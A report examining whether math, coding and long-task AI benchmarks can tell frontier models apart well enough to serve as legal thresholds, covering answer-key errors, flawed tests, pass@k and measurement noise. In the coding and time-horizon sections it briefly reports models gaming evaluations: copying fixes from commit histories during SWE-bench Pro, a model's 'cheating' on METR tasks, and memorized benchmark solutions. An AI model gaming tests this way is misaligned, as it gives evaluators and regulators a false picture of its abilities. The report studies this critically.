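Saturation is harder to judge when a benchmark contains errors, because the highest achievable score may be below 100%. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. On June 12, it released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, fixing 135 and removing 12. In Tier 4, it fixed 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43.

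Nineteen of the original 50 Tier 4 problems were therefore faulty. If none of them could be solved as written, the highest possible score was 62%. Some of the errors may have been less serious, but the reported scores suggest that the true ceiling was well below 100%. In January 2026 the record was 31% (15 of 48 problems), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a Google system raised it to 48% (23 of 48) in May. In June, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected set. These were different systems tested under different conditions, so the 27-point jump is only a rough indication of how much the errors mattered. A law with a threshold of 70% on the original Tier 4 might never have covered anyone.

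HLE has a similar problem, and how its organizers chose questions probably made it worse. If a proposed question came with a wrong answer, the models' answers would almost always differ from it, and the question would pass the filter as "too hard". If 3% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong answers, those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that passed. Expert reviewers would have caught some of them, but evidently not all. *HLE-Verified* (2026), an attempt to check and repair the exam, cites an estimate by the research organization FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. An expert who answered all those questions correctly would score around 70%, which is hard to reconcile with the 90% that Live Science gives for experts in their own fields.

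Near the ceiling, even a small share of errors can decide who crosses a threshold. If a share $e$ of the recorded answers is wrong and a model truly solves a share $p$ of the questions, its expected score is roughly

$$S \approx (1-e)\,p.$$

If the answer key to a 200-question test has 10 wrong answers, a model that answers every question correctly scores 190 points, which only just meets a 95% threshold. A model that answers 97% of the questions correctly scores about 92% and falls short. A weaker model that has memorized the key, including its mistakes, scores 100%, so a threshold this high detects contamination better than capability.

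Using a reference model avoids the worst of this, because the errors lower its score too. Corrections would still be a nuisance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch found a mistake in one problem statement in January 2026 and reran that problem for every model that had scored above 10%. If the scores had legal force, each correction could change which companies had duties, and a company just below or above the threshold would have good reason to look for errors.

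### Different tests, different leaders

Even with a perfect answer key, a regulator would have to decide which test matters, because models rank differently on different tests. GPT-6 Astra has the highest scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, but on HLE with tools it scores 57.2% in OpenAI's own table, against 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. HLE has 2,500 questions, so the standard error of each score is about one point, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

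If the law required a frontier model to match the best score on a benchmark, it would unreasonably exclude Astra based on HLE and Claude Fable 5 based on Tier 4. Allowing scores up to eight points below the best would include both, with Astra qualifying on HLE by 0.2 points, but would still exclude GPT-5.6 Sol on Tier 4.

Whether a law covers Sol can depend on the choice of test. In July 2026, a threshold of 10% on ARC-AGI-3 would have covered Claude Opus 5, at 30.2%, and excluded Sol, at 7.8%. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Sol and Astra the same score of 61 on its general index, five points behind Fable 5.1. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra instead led Epoch AI's index with 166, followed by Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. Both indexes place all three models close together near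 the top, which is about as much detail as a law needs, while a single reasoning test can put one of them far behind.

The tests separate generations of models better than they rank the current leaders. When Tier 4 was new, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 6.3% and most of the leading models scored 0% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026, and a few months later Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected set. Faulty problems could not plausibly explain a gap that large. Tier 4 would have worked in mid-2026 for a law that only has to distinguish the newest models from those of a year earlier.

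### Whether the tests measure general reasoning

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its tests are meant to measure how far AI still is from that. ARC-AGI-3 in particular calls for exploring an unfamiliar environment, building a model of how it works, choosing a goal and planning how to reach it. ARC Prize attributed Claude Opus 5's lead in July to better logical reasoning. It was also impressed by Astra, which invented a compact notation for tracking the games and, on the second harness, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. (This is an easier standard than the second-best of ten players used in the launch scoring.)

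ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra is AGI. It said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a model could saturate the test without being AGI. It also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

Some critics doubt that the scores show even that much general ability. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones. According to The Decoder, Guanghan Ning tested this idea with Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Fable 5 and the open-weight model Kimi K3, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8.

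This is one person's benchmark, and it can't show what Anthropic trained on. But the suspicion fits a wider pattern. The official ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, while Artificial Analysis' general index did not change. Part of that rise is due to how ARC Prize ran the test on Sol. Even so, a measure of general reasoning should not rise eightfold while a broad average stays flat. A regulator that relied on ARC-AGI-3 would conclude that Astra was a new class of model, when other tests show a modest improvement.

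Another objection to mathematics tests is that a correct final answer does not prove correct reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that models may reach correct answers through memory, pattern matching or shortcuts. This happened on Tier 4, where models had solved only three problems between them at launch, relying on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, told Sina's source that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. The objection matters less to a regulator than to a philosopher, because a model that can find valid shortcuts through research mathematics is capable in the sense that matters to the law, provided it can do the same elsewhere.

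Models that score well on hard questions can still fail easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, grouped into families of four variants. One task was to count the coffee mugs without steam rising from them in a picture. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

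Much of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that succeeds 97% of the time will get four independent attempts all right only 89% of the time. The stricter rule spreads the top five models over 12 points instead of two, but it magnifies random errors along with real differences. Because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, the spread may mainly reflect how well the models interpret images. The test does measure whether a model can be relied on to get every step right, which matters a lot in software work and which single-attempt exams largely miss.

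## Can coding benchmarks tell frontier models apart?

Since 2021, the tasks in coding benchmarks have grown from writing one short function to repairing large software projects. These benchmarks clearly separated successive generations of models, but each of the best-known ones has had problems when used to test frontier models.

### From short functions to whole projects

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, such as adding up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and the model writes the rest. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, then run the function and check that it returns the right values. OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-3 solved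 none.

Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on code from GitHub, which contained solutions to many published exercises. They released the problems, so later models could have trained on them. By 2025, the best score in Hobbhahn and colleagues' data had reached 97.0%.

LiveCodeBench deals with contamination by collecting new problems from programming contests and recording when each one appeared. A tester can then score a model only on problems newer than its training data. This helps, but two models with different training dates may be scored on different problems. To compare a new model with a reference model, a regulator would have to run both on problems newer than either model's training data, and would depend on the developers for the training dates.

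SWE-bench, released in 2023, moved from single functions to repositories, the collections of files that make up a software project. Its builders took bug reports that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects and restored each project to its state before the repair. The model gets the report and the old code, and returns a patch, a list of lines to add, change or remove. The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the model never sees. As in the leap-year example, the tests check both that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken, and the patch counts only if every test passes.

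These hidden tests usually come from the programmers who made the original repair, and they wrote them to check their own solution. Other valid solutions may therefore fail. SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up selection of 500 tasks, and SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, is a harder successor. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, which also helped create Humanity's Last Exam.)

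MLE-bench and Terminal-Bench grade the results of a task rather than a patch. In MLE-bench, the model trains machine-learning systems for past competitions from the website Kaggle, and its results are compared with those of the human competitors. This gives a finer scale than pass or fail, but competitors have published many of their solutions, so models may have seen them in training. Terminal-Bench gives the model a command line and a job such as setting up a server, then checks the final state of the machine. Both benchmarks are closer to long multistep work than to writing a function.

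### The number of attempts

Programmers rarely get everything right the first time, so Chen and colleagues also measured how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. They call this measure pass@k. The tester collects $n$ attempts at a problem, of which $c$ are correct, and calculates the chance that a random selection of $k$ attempts contains at least one correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

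The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from all $n$, and the numerator is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 are correct. The formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 7/10, or 30%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the 10 attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Pass@8 is 100%, because only seven attempts failed and any eight must include a correct one.

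Chen and colleagues show that treating 30% as the model's true success rate produces a score that is too low on average. In this case, that method gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Two testers using different methods could therefore report scores nine points apart from the same ten attempts.

The number of attempts matters even more. With 100 attempts per problem instead of one, Codex rose from 28.8% to 70.2%. Changing $k$ can also reverse the order of two models. In figures compiled by *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023), OpenAI's code-davinci-002 led a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code Llama by 47.0% to 43.3% on one attempt, but trailed it by 74.9% to 77.4% on ten. (The survey also found that different papers report inconsistent HumanEval scores for the same models, so the small gaps are less certain than the large effect of $k$.)

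Which $k$ a law should use depends on the risk it is meant to address. Pass@100 reflects what a user can achieve only if someone can pick out the one good program among a hundred, which is easy with the tests at hand and hard without them. Chen and colleagues tested a further-trained version of Codex, which solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% with the best of 100, but only 44.5% when they chose the attempt in which the model was most confident. An attacker can often see at once whether hostile code works, so a high $k$ is a reasonable measure of that danger. Pass@1 is a better measure for work that nobody will check.

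Evaluations that all report pass@1 may use different numbers of attempts per problem. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that StarCoder's developers used 200 attempts per problem for open-source models and 20 for models they could reach only through a paid interface. The number of attempts affects the precision of the score but not its expected value. If a model had a 30% chance of solving every HumanEval problem, the standard error of its score across repeated tests would be 3.6 percentage points with one attempt per problem, 0.8 with 20 and about 0.3 with 200. A legal threshold therefore has to fix the $k$ in pass@$k$ and should also set a minimum for $n$, the number of attempts per problem.

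### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because some tasks in the original SWE-bench were impossible to solve as written. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures.

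OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

- In about 49 tasks, the tests insist on details of the solution that the task never mentions. One set of tests looks for a function named `get_annotation`, so a model that fixes the bug without creating a function of that name fails.
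- In about 26, the tests check for features that the task doesn't ask for. One task describes a single error in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other errors that the original programmers fixed at the same time.
- The remaining 7 or so have assorted faults.

Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 usually solved. Few of those are likely to have tests that reject correct solutions, but many could have tests that accept incomplete ones.

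If the other 418 tasks are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. Any higher score would mean the model had passed some flawed tasks, and a score of 90% would mean it had passed at least 32. This wouldn't prove memorization, because a flawed task isn't always impossible. A model might guess the expected function name from the project's naming conventions, or happen to fix the neighboring errors as well.

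Scores below 83.6% are ambiguous too. If a benchmark has $N$ tasks, $B$ of them flawed, and a model passes $K$, then the share of sound tasks it has solved lies between

$$\frac{K-B}{N-B} \quad \text{and} \quad \min\left(1, \frac{K}{N-B}\right).$$

The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, or about 404 tasks solved. Depending on how many of those solved tasks were flawed, the model had solved between 77% and 97% of the sound ones. That range is far wider than the differences between leading models.

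Some of the passes probably come from memorized training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out anything they had memorized. GPT-5 could see the original repair, so a separate judge checked that it hadn't given too much away. All three models could reproduce the repair or exact wording from the task in some cases. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

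This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but much weaker evidence of how much their scores were inflated. OpenAI says models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but it doesn't estimate the effect in percentage points. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic's models had held the record on SWE-bench Verified for most of the benchmark's history. Still, some of OpenAI's best examples come from its own model, and it soon had to criticize the test it recommended instead.

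### The replacement fails too

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro because its contamination check had found fewer and milder cases in that benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

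An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. The 30% estimate lies between these two figures.

Strict tests and vague instructions lower a model's score, while tests that barely check the requested feature raise it by letting incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents did so for only 4.1%. A regulator therefore can't correct a score just by raising it to allow for impossible tasks.

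A model with the record score of 80.3% passes 587 of the 731 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound. At least 105 of its successes must therefore have been on tasks they considered broken. Weak tests could account for about 69 of these. For the other 36 or more, the model must have guessed or memorized the unstated requirements, or the flaws must have been less serious than the engineers thought.

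Models can also find the answers during the test. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A tester can prevent this by removing the later history, but contamination is harder to remove because it is in the model itself.

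### Old records and independent runs

Few of the published coding scores can be used to judge the models of December 2026. The record scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both predate GPT-6 Astra.

They also mix developers' own results with independent ones, which can differ widely. OpenAI reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified when it announced GPT-5 in August 2025. In Epoch AI's run, GPT-5 passed 61 of the 95 tasks (64%) in the subset that METR (2026) used for a study of code review. METR found that scores on this subset closely matched those on the full benchmark. The 11-point gap is rather uncertain with only 95 tasks, but it is nearly twice the six points by which the record rose over the next six months.

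| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 28.8% (Codex, 2021) | 97.0% (2025 data) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 40–52% (early 2025) | 80.9% (February 2026) |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) |

CAIS runs SWE-bench Pro on every model with the same simple harness, which offers only a command line, instead of each developer's preferred tools. This makes comparisons fairer, though it may understate what a model can do with tools designed for it. CAIS also had to repair faults in the software that manages the runs. A regulator with a reference model should at least test it and the model being assessed in the same way, rather than compare companies' announcements.

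The leading models' scores may still be too close to rank them. A SWE-bench Verified score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence of a better model. In METR's subset, Claude Opus 4 passed 60 tasks, GPT-5 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 63, which is too close to rank the three. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed only 30, so the test easily identifies it as the weakest of the four.

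### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Most software has to satisfy people as well as tests. METR asked four programmers who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by AI models. They decided whether to accept each patch without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. METR also included 47 original human patches to check how strict the reviewers were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, even though the projects had accepted all of them years before.

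After allowing for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they got only one attempt, while a human programmer can revise a patch after criticism. METR doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later ones may do better.

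The study also casts some doubt on OpenAI's audit. METR showed maintainers patches that had failed the tests, and the maintainers found valid ones for only 1 of 27 tasks, whereas OpenAI found flaws in more than half of its sample. The difference is partly due to sampling, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing. OpenAI also counted any task whose tests could reject a good solution, while METR counted only tasks whose tests had rejected one. The two results are compatible, but METR's suggests that faulty tests lowered the models' scores by less than the 16% figure might imply.

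If maintainers reject the same share of every model's passing patches, the models stay in the same order, so a threshold based on a reference model is unaffected. The order can change if that share differs between models, and METR found some evidence that it does. GPT-5 scored about the same as the two newest Claude models on the tests, but its code quality was substantially worse.

### Developers' speed and finished software

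Models with better test scores should eventually improve programmers' work. In its first trial, in early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task that experienced open-source developers wanted to do. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to make them faster.

A follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had also taken part in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. The intervals run from 38% faster to 9% slower for returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for new recruits, so both include no effect.

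METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

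Other methods can overstate the gain instead. METR (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13 across seven people, which METR treats as a soft upper limit. People often use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and saving time on unnecessary work adds little value. Together, the trials and transcripts suggest that developers had become faster by early 2026, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

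A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tools raised commits (the bundles of changes that programmers record as they work) by about 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases of finished software by 30%.

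The 180% and 30% figures are not quite comparable because only the first includes agents that work unsupervised, which cannot publish a release themselves. Without these agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than 30%. The table separates autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, from interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside a developer.

| Developer's weekly output | Effect of autocomplete | Added effect of interactive agents |
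|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Proposed changes (pull requests) | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

People may adopt new tools just when they are about to work harder. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting rise of 23%. Even if all of that rise came from busy periods rather than from Docker, most of the AI agents' effect on commits would remain. The 20% rise in releases is less certain, because busy periods could account for a rise of that size. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in several app stores but no increase in total use.

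A bottleneck in code review explains much of the gap. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies and found that after they adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers left more comments. This fits METR's finding that code can pass its tests and still need work. A small rise in releases therefore isn't evidence of a weak model, since a company with too few reviewers might release no more software even if its AI wrote perfect code.

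Data on developers' output contain one sign that differences between frontier models matter in practice. Among the first developers to adopt Claude Code, the tool's effect on commits was stable while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after the release of Opus 4.5. But the data end in December 2025, only weeks after that release, and cover developers who were keen enough to adopt the tool at once.

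*Research acceleration* (2026) gives more recent figures from OpenAI's own research. It estimates that the company's agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the tasks differ from those in public benchmarks, but the figures still give reason to doubt that a model with 80% on SWE-bench Pro can do 80% of a programmer's work.

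A regulator needs evidence about differences between models, which few of these studies were designed to provide. A newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), was designed to compare models. It gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This is an early result from a single task, and recruiting a panel of researchers for every new model would be impractical. But a regulator could run a few such trials to check whether a gap in coding scores corresponds to a gap in useful work.

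## Can tests of long multistep tasks tell frontier models apart?

Tasks longer than a single bug fix should separate strong models well, because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. METR's time horizon, the best-known test of this kind, shows very large differences between models released years apart, but is much less reliable for comparing models released within a few months of each other.

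### Planning on paper and carrying out a plan

A model can be good at writing plans but bad at carrying them out. When it writes a plan, it has all the facts at the start and nothing changes while it works. Once it starts carrying the plan out, files turn out to be missing, programs return errors, and an early mistake may go unnoticed for an hour.

PlanBench, from researchers at Arizona State University, tests whether models can write correct plans, without having them carry the plans out. Many of its problems involve stacking blocks, one at a time. For example, if block C sits on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, the right plan is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. A program checks that every move is legal and that the last one reaches the goal. A disguised version replaces the names of the moves and objects with unrelated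 words but keeps the logic, so a model can't rely on having read about blocks.

In 2024, PlanBench's creators reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 block problems but only 52.8% of the disguised versions. The plain versions were therefore almost saturated two years before the models of December 2026 and can hardly separate them. The disguised versions left more room for improvement at the time, but even a perfect score would not show whether the model could act on its plans.

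OSWorld 2.0 tests that ability with 108 workflows that the model must complete through a computer's graphical interface. A person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per workflow, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes the workflows as requiring the model to carry information between applications and past records while the state of the machine changes, until the final product is complete.

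The benchmark has two scoring rules. Each workflow $i$ receives a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the formulas for combining them:

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

The binary score counts only workflows with full credit. Suppose one model completes 20 of 100 workflows perfectly and earns no credit on the rest, while a second earns 70% credit on every workflow. The first model scores 20 under both the binary and partial-credit rules. The second scores 0 under the binary rule and 70 under the partial-credit rule, so the two rules rank the models in opposite order.

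When OSWorld 2.0 launched in June 2026, the best model fully completed 20.6% of the workflows. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra the world's best computer-use model and reports a score of 72.6%, but that figure includes partial credit. The two numbers can't be compared, because a model with a partial-credit score of 72.6% could have fully completed anywhere from none to 72.6% of the workflows. The set of tasks can also differ. *RSIAgent*, for example, reports results on an 82-task offline subset. A statute that set a threshold on OSWorld 2.0 would have to name the scoring rule and the task list along with the percentage.

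The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to paid work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours. AI agents received the same brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent of October 2025 succeeded on six projects (2.5%). One project more or less would have changed that score by a sixth, so the test could not rank the models of its time. It may be more informative for newer models, but people have to judge every result, which makes it slow and expensive to repeat for each release.

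### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's method expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to one very slow person. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
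2. The model attempts each task six times, up to a limit on time and tokens.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 100% success on very short tasks toward zero on very long ones. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also explains, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four to eight.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

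The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. The people who set the times have about five years of relevant experience on average.

If $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes on the original suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points determine the curve. The chance of success is 0.8 at 27 minutes, which means $(27/289)^{\beta}$ must equal $1/0.8 - 1 = 0.25$, so $\beta$ is about 0.585. For a one-hour task, $(60/289)^{0.585}$ is about 0.40, so the chance of success is 1/1.40, or about 71%.

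| Length of task | Implied success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The curve is rather flat. Each doubling of the task length divides the odds of success by only 1.5, so a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in the horizon. If Opus 4.5's true success rate on 289-minute tasks were 45% instead of 50%, and the steepness of the curve stayed the same, its horizon would be about 205 minutes.

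The name "time horizon" can also mislead, because it measures how hard tasks are rather than how long an agent works on them. METR points out that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

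### The choice of success rate

Suppose a law covered every model with a time horizon of at least eight hours. Opus 4.5 would fall well short if the horizon were measured at a 50% success rate, but it would be covered at 40%, where the same curve gives a horizon of 9.6 hours.

The choice of success rate also matters for stronger models. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of about four, the highest on the version of METR's chart that Naam reproduces in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. An eight-hour threshold would include it at 50% and exclude it at 80%. The success rate can also determine whether a new model counts as an advance. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as that of older models.

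Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that reliability is the central weakness of these systems. He also notes that METR's existing tasks leave plenty of room to measure improvement at a stricter success rate. An 80% threshold would therefore remain measurable for longer, which would help a regulator. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extrapolating the curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure shouldn't be taken seriously.

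Repeating each task measures reliability more directly. ShellBench, released in November 2026, tests models on personal chores in an environment with emails, calendars, outdated information and phishing attempts, and runs each chore three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the best score but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. A law about unsupervised work could reasonably require success on every run, though fewer models would then qualify.

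### How fast the horizon grows

The original 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated. The table shows how much the horizon would grow in a year at each doubling time.

| Models included | Suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
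|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days | 17-fold |

The shorter doubling times in recent years suggest that progress has accelerated, but part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. The enlarged suite shows faster growth than the old one even for the same starting year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Switching to the enlarged suite raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and cut that of one GPT-4 version from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. A three-hour threshold would have excluded GPT-5 before the update and covered it afterwards.

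In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of a statistical fit that discourages extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less (METR, 2026). All the figures in the table predate it. A model recorded at 9.5 hours could have dropped to 7.6, below an eight-hour threshold, without a new test.

### Too few long tasks

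The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 times are estimates. Only five tasks in the suite take a person 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, and in May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

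The intervals below come from METR's January and June reports, Metavert, and Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The first three rows predate the March correction.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
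| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

GPT-4 is easy to tell apart from the other models. But the intervals of GPT-5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sol all include eight hours, so an eight-hour threshold would have left the status of four leading models in doubt over a period of less than a year. Only Mythos Preview's interval lies entirely above eight hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, METR's David Rein told people to take the noise seriously, and in a note from METR (2026), one of the main authors of the method said that many people overstate its precision.

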